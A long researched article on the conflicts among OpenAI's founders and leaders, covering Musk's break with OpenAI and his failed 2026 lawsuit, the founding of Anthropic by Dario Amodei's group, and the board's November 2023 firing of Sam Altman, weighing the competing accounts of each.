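Musk later gave a less friendly reason for ending his funding of OpenAI. OPB reports that he blames deceptive conduct of the kind the board noticed when it fired Altman in 2023. Altman, also at the trial, said that Musk "had abandoned us", broke his promises and put the company in a very difficult position.

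The emails from early 2018 fit better with a third explanation, that Musk thought OpenAI would fail without Tesla and had lost the argument about who should run it. He complained about money, management and Google, but he accused nobody of lying. He also didn't act as if he had caught Altman deceiving him. When Altman sent him a draft of OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, in April 2018, he answered "Sounds fine". He may have had grievances he didn't put in writing, and in September 2017 he had already suspected his colleagues of using him, though he suspected Brockman and Sutskever more than Altman.

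That December, Musk said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%." He said even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He was badly wrong about OpenAI's prospects but right that it would need billions. By March 2019 Altman was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money.

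Altman sent Musk the announcement five days before he planned to publish it. In the published emails, Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new arm, and his silence on everything else mattered in court seven years later.

### The founding of xAI

Musk's first recorded accusation of bad faith came on October 23, 2022, when he texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion. He said he had provided almost all of the early funding, and called the outcome "a bait and switch". Altman agreed that "this feels bad". He said OpenAI had offered Musk equity when it set up the capped-profit arm, that it had seen no other way to raise enough capital, and that he held no equity himself.

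OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after this exchange and Musk founded xAI in 2023, so he distrusted OpenAI's leaders before he had a chatbot company to promote. The reason for his distrust is less clear. Altman asked Zilis for advice before replying, and she couldn't tell whether Musk minded having no stock, minded that people still associated him with OpenAI, or disagreed with its direction. Zilis had worked closely with both men, so given her uncertainty, the text shouldn't be treated as proof that Musk objected to Altman's character.

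Musk's public statements in early 2023 were mostly about OpenAI as an institution. In February, he wrote on Twitter that he had intended it to be an open-source nonprofit and a counterweight to Google, but that it had become a closed, profit-maximising company effectively controlled by Microsoft. In an April interview with Tucker Carlson, he brought up his old quarrel with Page and said he would start an AI project that sought the truth above all and tried to understand the universe. He now distrusted both Google and OpenAI, and said he would offer a third option. OpenAI's founders had justified creating it in much the same way in 2015.

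Musk also had commercial reasons for starting xAI. In May 2023, he sent an email about the finances of Twitter, which he had bought the previous autumn. In the email, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces from a different lawsuit, Musk wrote that xAI should pay for a purchase of graphics chips, and that Twitter would "benefit greatly" from xAI's work because Twitter needed machine learning for its recommendations and search. He was giving instructions about unpaid bills and had no reason to impress an audience, so the email is good evidence that he saw xAI partly as a way to improve a business he already owned. It doesn't show that his worries about OpenAI were insincere.

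Musk would probably have founded an AI lab even if someone other than Altman had led OpenAI. If Brockman had been chief executive and had taken the same money from Microsoft, Musk's complaint on Twitter would have applied word for word. Musk had wanted to run an AI company since at least 2017, he had pushed Tesla towards AI in 2018, and after ChatGPT the market was obvious. Distrust of Altman may have made him start xAI sooner, and it seems to have had a much larger effect on his decision to sue.

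Musk's lab also resembles the one he criticises. WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* says Musk and Sam Altman ended up with "remarkably similar visions" for generative AI. xAI sells subscriptions to its chatbot, Grok, and licenses AI tools to businesses. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. Brockman and Sutskever argued that no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions, and this argument applies to Musk at xAI as much as to anyone at OpenAI. Musk could answer that a third strong lab spreads power more widely than two, but that is a reason for xAI to exist, not for him to control it.

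### The 2025 bid for OpenAI

In February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Musk said it was time for OpenAI to return to being open-source and focused on safety. Altman declined within hours and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer a few days later, and its chair, Bret Taylor, called it an attempt to disrupt a competitor.

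At the time, OpenAI was trying to convert its for-profit arm into a more ordinary company, which meant deciding how much the nonprofit should receive for giving up some of its rights. A high outside offer made it harder to justify paying the nonprofit little. Musk's lawyers told the court he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped the conversion, which suggests blocking it was at least one of his aims. But if the board had accepted, Musk would have gained the control he had failed to get in 2017. The bid is therefore consistent with Musk acting as a donor to protect the charity or as a rival to take it over.

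OpenAI took the second view and countersued, calling the bid part of a "years-long harassment campaign". The judge found these counterclaims legally sufficient to proceed, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. The ruling meant only that the claims would be valid if OpenAI could prove the facts it alleged.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk had sued in 2024, and his complaint that November contained 26 claims. According to Fortune (2026), he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. One was breach of charitable trust, meaning they had misused money he gave for a charitable purpose. The other was unjust enrichment, meaning they had profited unfairly from it. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. All the defendants denied the claims.

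Musk dropped his fraud claims, which would have most directly required the jurors to decide whether Altman had lied to him, but his lawyers still made honesty the centre of their case. The remedies he sought were also quite personal. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs, as well as to undo OpenAI's conversion and award up to $134 billion to its nonprofit. Asking for nothing for himself supports his claim that he was acting for the charity. But xAI would have benefited a great deal from a court order that removed its main rival's leaders and upended that rival's finances.

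The trial lasted three weeks, with 12 days in court. Musk told the jurors that the case was very simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had sued because he couldn't control the company. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) describes the closing arguments:

- Steven Molo, for Musk, said that the nonprofit was only nominally in charge and had hired its first employees a month before the trial. He told the jurors that if they couldn't trust Altman, the defendants "cannot win".
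- Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, said that no evidence showed any restrictions on Musk's donations or any promise to stay a nonprofit. She called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates" and said that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman.

Eddy's claim about the witnesses needs some qualification, because several of them called Altman dishonest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two former directors also testified about the board's decision to fire him. This doesn't strictly contradict Eddy, since someone can support Altman's account of the nonprofit and still think he is often dishonest. It was also awkward for Brockman to reveal that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's reporter had not seen a "smoking-gun document" for either side.

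### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding immediately and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

The time limit for a breach of charitable trust was three years, so the question was roughly whether Musk had grounds to sue before 2021. He said that his concerns about the for-profit arm arose only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, which, by his account, led OpenAI to remove the cap on profits. WIRED reports that other evidence suggested he had doubts earlier. The emails from 2018 and 2019, in which Zilis and Altman told him about the capped-profit plan, probably weakened his claim. However, Daily Journal notes that the judge had earlier refused to end the case on these grounds,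 because Musk's version of events would have put his claims within the limit.

The jurors ruled only on whether Musk had sued in time and never reached his actual allegations, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) points out. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether Altman kept his promises to Musk. It also doesn't establish that Musk lied, since a person can miss a filing deadline while sincerely believing that the wrong came later.

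Both sides claimed more than the jury found. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it", but the jury made no such finding. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, said that Musk had held back his claims to use as a competitor's weapon, which the jury didn't find either. Savitt also called the decision "a substantive one", which is better supported insofar as the jurors must have rejected Musk's timeline, an important part of his story. WIRED mentions that several jurors had expressed unfavourable views of Musk before their selection, though the judge said there was substantial evidence for their finding.

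Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. An appeal could be difficult because the judge suggested that the timing was a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on the facts. On November 26, 2026, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) still described the case as a loss for Musk and mentioned no ruling on appeal.

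Several legal disputes between Musk and OpenAI remain unresolved. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July Gonzalez Rogers appointed another judge to mediate Musk's antitrust claims and everything else in the California case that had not reached final judgment. In June, a different judge dismissed, for the second time, xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of poaching its staff to obtain trade secrets. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas, accusing it of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September, and a jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027.

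## The founding of Anthropic, 2020–2021

While Musk, Brockman and Sutskever were fighting over control of OpenAI in 2017, Dario Amodei was losing confidence in two of them. Three years later he and his sister Daniela left with a group of colleagues to found Anthropic, and by then he distrusted Altman too.

The public has far fewer documents about this split than about Musk's, so most of the story depends on journalists' interviews, often with people who work for one of the two rivals. Three accounts matter most, and they have different emphases:

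- Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal, in a 2026 article that To Vima republished, dwell on fights with Brockman over power and credit.
- Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), which The Atlantic excerpted, pays more attention to whether Altman was honest. 龙 and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) both summarise the excerpt, and they disagree on some details.
- Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) treats the split as largely ideological, especially in the chapter *Gods and Demons*.

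### The layoffs and the plan to sell AGI

Amodei and Brockman got on well at first. In 2016 Amodei was a researcher at Google and shared a house in San Francisco with Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy that took the dangers of AI seriously. Brockman knew Daniela from Stripe and often visited. The three men once argued about whom AI's makers should tell about what was coming. Brockman thought they should tell all 300 million Americans, while Amodei preferred to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman later saw this argument as an early sign of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. It evidently did little harm at the time, because Amodei joined OpenAI within months and stayed up late with Brockman training AI to play video games.

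According to Hagey and Jin, the trouble began in 2017, when one of OpenAI's early projects was failing. Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee's important contributions. OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff, including someone who would later co-found Anthropic. Amodei watched his colleagues being dismissed one by one and thought it was needlessly cruel. The staff lost much of their confidence in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs, even though Musk had asked for the list. The complaint was about how the two treated people, and it comes from unnamed sources.

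That autumn, Amodei hired an ethics and policy adviser, who suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies, and eventually governments, to coordinate. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to destabilise the world order. Amodei considered the idea close to treason and thought about quitting.

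According to 龙's summary, Brockman and Sutskever devised the "Countries Plan", as Roose's sources called it, to auction rights to OpenAI's future technology to governments. They reasoned that governments would eventually seize anything so important to national security, so OpenAI might as well sell the technology while it needed the money. According to 量子位, the plan began as an international alliance to develop AGI and share the benefits, and only later became a contest between countries for priority access.

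OpenAI denies that it ever considered selling AGI to any country. Its spokesperson told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration. The two ideas may be similar, because a project that governments pay to join, and that gives them early use of what it builds, could be described as either a collaboration or a sale.

The best evidence is the email Amodei sent to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives in December 2017. He warned that the plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He wrote this three years before he left, when he had no rival company to promote. He probably wouldn't have mentioned atrocities if the proposal had been an ordinary research partnership, though the email doesn't prove that OpenAI would have gone through with a sale. At this stage he doubted the judgement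 and values of Brockman and Sutskever, and Altman was barely involved.

The accounts also differ on how long OpenAI considered the idea. Hagey and Jin say people there discussed it briefly, but according to both summaries of Roose, OpenAI shelved it when Microsoft invested, which would have been well over a year later.

### Altman's promises in 2018

When Musk left in early 2018, Altman took his place. He and Amodei agreed that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two wouldn't be in charge, and Altman agreed. Soon afterwards, in a meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

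Strictly speaking, Altman could have kept both promises, since being able to remove the chief executive isn't the same as running the company. But the two men Amodei wanted out of power would have had power over his boss, and Amodei learned of this by accident. This seems to be the first time he had reason to doubt Altman's candour. The evidence is thin, because Hagey and Jin reconstructed these private conversations about eight years later from sources they don't name. They cite no written record of either promise and include no reply from Altman.

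By this account, Amodei didn't ask to run OpenAI in 2018 and accepted Altman as its leader, which suggests that he did not simply want the top job.

### Brockman and the language models

The next fight was over GPT, the series of language models that grew out of work by the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford. Daniela Amodei and Radford led the project together, and Dario was research director. Brockman wanted to work on it, but Dario did not want him involved at all. Brockman appealed to Altman, who pressed Dario to let him join. Daniela offered to step down from leading the project if Brockman joined, but Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another way.

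At a staff meeting, Dario then listed his reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman. Hagey and Jin report that Radford was mortified because he felt that senior executives were using his preferences in a proxy war. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

The Amodeis clearly distrusted Brockman, but the reason is less clear. Nobody in the article accuses him of lying about the project or wanting to do something dangerous with it. According to 龙, Amodei thought Brockman was reckless and hungry for power, and the Countries Plan could have given Amodei that impression. But a founder isn't reckless for wanting to join his company's most promising research, and Amodei could just as well be described as protecting his own control of that research. The basic story should be fairly reliable, since the staff meeting had many witnesses.

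### The terms of the Microsoft deal

According to Roose and Hao, Altman's standing with Amodei suffered most from a dispute over Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. In its Charter, OpenAI had promised that if another project with good safety practices came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Amodei feared that Microsoft could block this. He wanted the contract to say that Microsoft couldn't veto a future acquisition of OpenAI, since being acquired was the most likely way for OpenAI to combine with the other project.

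The two summaries of Roose differ on what happened next. According to 龙, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the term, and Amodei became convinced that Altman was lying and had either conceded it to get the deal done or never raised it. 量子位 writes that Altman promised to deal with the matter, failed to get the term into the contract and let Amodei believe that the two sides had discussed it. Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute.

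Both versions contain much the same charge, that Altman misled a senior colleague about a negotiation the colleague couldn't observe. Microsoft's negotiators would presumably know whether Altman ever raised the clause, but neither summary includes their recollections. Hao also lists Altman's lack of transparency about the Microsoft deal among Amodei's grievances. She adds a broader complaint that Altman seemed compelled to tell people what they wanted to hear, and that they discovered the misdirection too late. Hagey and Jin leave out the Microsoft deal, which is odd if it mattered as much as the other two books suggest.

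Amodei began writing down occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. He had probably largely made up his mind about Altman by then, so he was unlikely to record the promises Altman kept. One complaint dates from 2020, when OpenAI was letting selected customers try GPT-3. Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers and later said he had found a longer one that Altman hadn't mentioned. 量子位 places this before the Microsoft investment, which must be wrong, since the trial began the year after the investment. Neither summary includes Altman's side. He may have hidden the second list or sent an old one.

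That year Altman also suggested giving the rapper Kanye West early access to GPT-3. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and a future co-founder of Anthropic, thought this was too risky and stopped it. Clark's objection was to Altman's judgement, not his honesty, and OpenAI evidently resolved it through its ordinary process.

Amodei could be secretive too. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports that he wrote memos on a computer with no internet connection and handed out printed copies. He also made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private at a time when OpenAI still encouraged staff to share their research. Before GPT-3's training started, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, which delayed Microsoft's investment for several months. Amodei was secretive because he thought some research was dangerous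 to spread, but colleagues outside his circle had some grounds for feeling that he was the one hiding things.

### The accusation of plotting

In early 2020, Altman called Dario and Daniela into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another top executive, so Daniela called her into the room. The executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said he heard it from her, and the siblings began shouting at him.

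If Hagey and Jin's account is right, Altman contradicted himself within minutes in front of the same people. Their article doesn't include his version. The executive may have been backing away from something she had said in confidence, in which case Altman had a real tip but handled it badly. The story is easier to check than most because four people were present, but one of them is Altman and the two who accuse him now run a competitor.

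By this point Altman distrusted the Amodeis as well. In March 2020, he asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long review of Daniela, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He showed it beforehand to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the fight grew so intense that Brockman offered to withdraw the review. From what we know of these documents, they seem to have come from an ordinary and very unpleasant office feud, and had little to do with who should control AGI.

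### The exit negotiations

Amodei had been thinking about leaving for at least a year. In 2019 he wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure might well override it. He considered moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked on scaling laws, suggested that the people who cared most about safety should start their own company instead.

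In 2020, the seven future founders set up a secret Slack channel named "BATNA", a business-school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", meaning what you will do if talks fail. Amodei then told Altman his conditions for staying. According to Roose, the main one was that the safety team could veto product launches. 龙 adds that Amodei expected Altman to refuse and hoped to push him into a compromise. In Hagey and Jin's account, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and Amodei said that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

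Amodei may have made all of these demands, but they reflect different kinds of distrust. A veto for the safety team would constrain any chief executive, so it addresses distrust of the institution, while refusing to work with Brockman is personal. Asking to report to the board could be either, since it would have let Amodei bypass Altman in particular or commercial management in general.

When the talks failed, the group hired lawyers and Daniela led the negotiations over what they called "The Divorce". The two sides agreed that the departing group could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks but then had to stop for a year. The group could take some internal research documents, and each side promised not to disparage the other in public. At an online all-staff meeting in December 2020, Amodei announced that he and six others were leaving to start an organisation focused on safety. Clark typed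 "I love you all" into the chat. Moments later, OpenAI removed the seven from the meeting and locked their laptops.

### How Amodei has explained the break

| Date | Occasion | Reason or worry |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Email to OpenAI executives | The Countries Plan would feed an arms race |
| 2019 | Email to colleagues | Commercial pressure might override safety |
| Late 2020 | Memo in his final weeks at OpenAI | AI needs companies that put the public good first |
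| 2022 | Future of Life Institute podcast, with Daniela | A small group wanted to pursue a shared vision of safety research |
| 2024 | Lex Fridman's podcast | It is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision |
| 2025 | Interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz | A company's leaders must be honest and sincere |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg's "The Circuit with Emily Chang" | He had a different vision and didn't trust them |

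Dario Amodei has talked more about trust over time. In 2022, he and Daniela described Anthropic by what they wanted to build and said little about Altman. In 2024, he denied to Fridman that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialisation, noting that they had built GPT-3 and that he had been involved in selling it. In June 2026, he asked a Bloomberg interviewer, in a remark quoted by Business Today, why anyone would argue with a person "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". He added that he was "completely at peace" with each company doing things its own way.

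By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for nearly everything, which is a reason to be wary of the later remarks. But the promise not to disparage each other gave Amodei a good reason to talk about vision in the early years, whatever he believed. Someone who spoke to Amodei while he was still at OpenAI told Roose that Amodei already thought people without integrity were running the company. The distrust was therefore probably real in 2020, though years of rivalry may have made it seem more important.

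Amodei's 2026 remark is also ambiguous. He said he didn't trust "them", which could mean Altman, Brockman or OpenAI's leadership as a whole, and he mentioned vision before trust.

### Credit and power

Amodei told people that Altman played down his role at OpenAI. He was annoyed that Brockman went on a podcast to discuss the company's Charter, to which Amodei had contributed more. In 2018, Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to discover that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about.

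In 2019, Dario Amodei asked for a promotion to vice president of research. Altman agreed, and in November he emailed the board that Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. He also wrote that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". The email is one of the few documents from the time that Hagey and Jin quote, and it is mostly about status. It shows that the two men were bargaining over recognition a year before the split, although Altman wrote it and may have chosen to present the problem as one of status.

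Some colleagues thought Amodei used safety to get his way. One told Roose that Amodei would declare something the morally right thing to do, which was a shortcut to winning any argument. 量子位 writes that managers suspected him of using safety to take control of decisions, and that some people at OpenAI still think the Amodeis want power and are better at presenting their ambition in moral language.

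Wounded pride probably made the split more likely, but it doesn't explain the split very well by itself, because Amodei got the promotion and publicity he asked for and still left about a year later. There is also some evidence that he wasn't determined to run his own lab. He considered a job at DeepMind, where he would have worked under Hassabis, and it was Kaplan who suggested founding a company.

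The demand for a veto is harder to interpret. A veto would have given Amodei a great deal of power, because he led the team that would hold it. But anyone who believed that his boss had misled him about customers and contracts would want the same protection. The best way to tell whether Amodei wanted power or protection would have been to offer the veto to someone independent and see whether he accepted. Nobody reports that Altman offered this or that Amodei proposed it.

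### The memo on market and public-good companies

In his final weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, such as OpenAI, think they improve the world by building and selling helpful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI more broadly. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

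The memo's argument is about institutions. If Altman had resigned the next day, OpenAI would still have been a market company by Amodei's definition, and Amodei could have made the same objection to any successor who sold products to pay for research. The memo also fits what Amodei told Fridman four years later, since he wanted a company to be one-quarter market and objected to commerce taking priority, not to commerce itself.

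Amodei had practical reasons to put it this way. He was about to invite colleagues to join him, and a principle would attract them more than a personal grievance. Employees also rarely circulate memos accusing their chief executive of lying. But he had made a similar point about commercial pressure in a 2019 email, before there was any company to recruit for, so he didn't invent the argument when he left.

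In his available writing from 2019 and 2020, as in his 2017 email, Amodei attacks commercial pressure and a type of company but not the leaders' characters. His distrust of the institution is therefore better established than his distrust of Altman, though his private notes could change this if they became public.

Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that Amodei and his co-founders disagreed fundamentally with Altman about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Amodei therefore saw Altman's evasions as immoral behaviour that could put humanity at risk, where others might have seen a fairly typical Silicon Valley executive. If she is right, Altman's conduct wasn't enough to cause the split without Amodei's beliefs about what was at stake, and an employee who thought OpenAI was an ordinary software company might have objected to the same conduct but stayed.

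### The group's own part in speeding up AI

Critics within the AI safety community argue that Anthropic's founders had little standing to complain about recklessness, because they had done as much as anyone to make models more powerful. Amodei's 2017 essay "Big Blob of Compute" argued that larger models would be more intelligent, and it helped push OpenAI towards language models. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed other companies how much they could gain by making models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as any comparable earlier model.

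According to Hao's book, Amodei was the one who pressed for that size. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best chips then available, and he wanted to use all of them at once for a single model. Before then, people in the field considered a few dozen chips a lot. Many OpenAI researchers doubted that his plan would work, and some argued for scaling up more gradually. Amodei insisted, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him. The computer came with the same Microsoft investment whose terms Amodei distrusted.

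Amodei defended scaling up language models on safety grounds. His team wanted to teach AI systems human preferences by having people rate their behaviour, and he told Hao in 2019 that this required a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about values. He also believed that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, giving it time to make the model safe before others caught up. The critics answer that nobody else was ready to spend so much on language models, so OpenAI had no one to stay ahead of, and that publishing the results helped others catch up. Hao's reporting partly supports them, since she found that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, although the leaders of Google and Meta held back until ChatGPT came out.

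The critics are right that Anthropic's founders sped up AI. Amodei was among the people at OpenAI who pushed hardest to train larger models quickly, so the split can't be explained simply as cautious researchers leaving a company that was moving too fast. Amodei disagreed with Altman about when to release the models, to whom, and who should decide. Anyone who plans to build something dangerous quickly and then hold it back needs to trust whoever controls its release. The scaling strategy therefore made Altman's trustworthiness matter more to Amodei and gave him a reason to fight for control over launches, whichever of the two he cared about more.

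Leaving OpenAI did not resolve the tension. In his 2021 vision for Anthropic, Amodei described a lab of about 50 people and estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. It is hard to see how such a small lab could have raised that much without becoming a market company itself.

### Would a different chief executive have kept them?

The realistic alternatives to Altman were worse from Amodei's point of view. Brockman and Sutskever were the obvious internal candidates in 2018, but Amodei had agreed to stay only if neither was in charge. Musk had wanted the job in 2017, but he had prompted the layoffs. Amodei would probably have left sooner if any of the three had been chief executive.

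An outsider might have done better. If an experienced research manager had taken over in 2018, signed the same contract with Microsoft and told Amodei plainly that he could not get the clause he wanted, Amodei would have disliked the deal. But he had stayed after the Countries Plan, which offended him much more, and he would probably have stayed for a while under a leader he believed, especially one who kept Brockman away from his work.

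It is less likely that he would have stayed for good. The outsider would still have needed billions of dollars for computers and would have had to sell something to raise the money, so the worry in his 2019 email would have remained. After GPT-3, the group also knew how to build the most advanced language models, and investors would have been glad to fund the group. Distrust of Altman and Brockman probably determined when Anthropic began and how many people left together. Without it, some of the same researchers might well have started a lab a few years later, perhaps after ChatGPT showed how much money they could make.

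This judgement applies best to Dario Amodei, whose reasons are the best documented. Daniela had her own quarrels with Brockman, and Clark disagreed with Altman at least once over who should get GPT-3. Much less is known about why the other four left. Some may have distrusted Altman, while others may simply have wanted to keep working with Amodei.

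## The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

Amodei could act on his distrust of Altman only by arguing or leaving, but OpenAI's directors could fire Altman. They did so on Friday, November 17, 2023, and agreed the following Tuesday to take him back. OpenAI had told the public that its board was a safeguard against a leader who went wrong, so these five days are the best test so far of whether such a safeguard works.

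### The board's powers and members

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that the nonprofit's board would control the new company and that the mission would come before returns to investors. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains the legal structure. The nonprofit controlled a small holding company, which was the general partner (the one with the power to manage) of the partnership in which employees and outside investors held stakes. The holding company also managed the subsidiary that Microsoft partly owned. Whoever controlled the nonprofit's board therefore controlled every company beneath it, and the investors in the partnership had signed an agreement accepting this.

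Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023 without getting a seat on the board. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but Confino (2023) explains in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that OpenAI's investors could not. The directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose, so they were free to make a decision that lost investors a great deal of money.

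Altman himself had told Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important," a remark quoted in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023).

The board had six members that autumn. Altman, Brockman (who chaired it) and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors with no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University centre for security and technology. Removing Altman required four votes, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote.

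### How the directors came to distrust Altman

Toner said the decision to fire Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her video testimony, in which she said the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

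The independent directors had some grounds of their own. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of a reported account, lists several:

- In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
- Microsoft ran a test of GPT-4 in India that the committee had not approved, and Altman did not inform the directors.
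- The directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

Zilis, who had also been a director, testified that the board voiced "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without properly communicating with it. She is not a neutral witness in Musk's lawsuit, since she has worked for him for years and has four children with him.

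McCauley described "buckets of concerns" and repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and were hearing that others in the company had started copying his dishonesty. She was partly worried about whether the board could do its job. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive, so they can't supervise the company if they can't believe him.

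Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the firing, according to his sworn deposition of October 1, 2025, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He objected to the word "planning" because removing Altman had not seemed feasible for most of that time. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and a series of departures eventually produced such a board. At the trial in May 2026, he added that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

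The firing clearly reflected distrust of Altman himself. According to Hao's reporting, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises, Sutskever told three of the directors that Altman was not the man to have "the finger on the button for AGI". In court, Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

### The memo

Sutskever set out his case against Altman in a 52-page document after one of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him whether he had screenshots. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman.

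He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

Sarah Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked him at the deposition where his claims had come from. Most or all of the screenshots and many of the stories came from Murati.

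| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | What he had not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with the executive Brad Lightcap | He did not ask Lightcap |
| Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about a colleague's view on safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, with screenshots | He did not ask the colleague, Jason Kwon, or know whether the model went through review |
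| Altman retaliated subtly when Murati criticised him | Murati, with screenshots | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had been present at meetings between them |
| Altman told Sutskever and his colleague Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run | His own experience | – |

The first two claims are the weakest. The one about Y Combinator had passed through at least two people before Sutskever wrote it down, and the one about Stripe had nothing to do with whether Altman was honest. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He had "fully believed" Murati. In the memo he suggested that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had.

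Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. This was a substantial admission, but when Eddy asked whether he had later learned facts that changed his view about the safety review, he said no.

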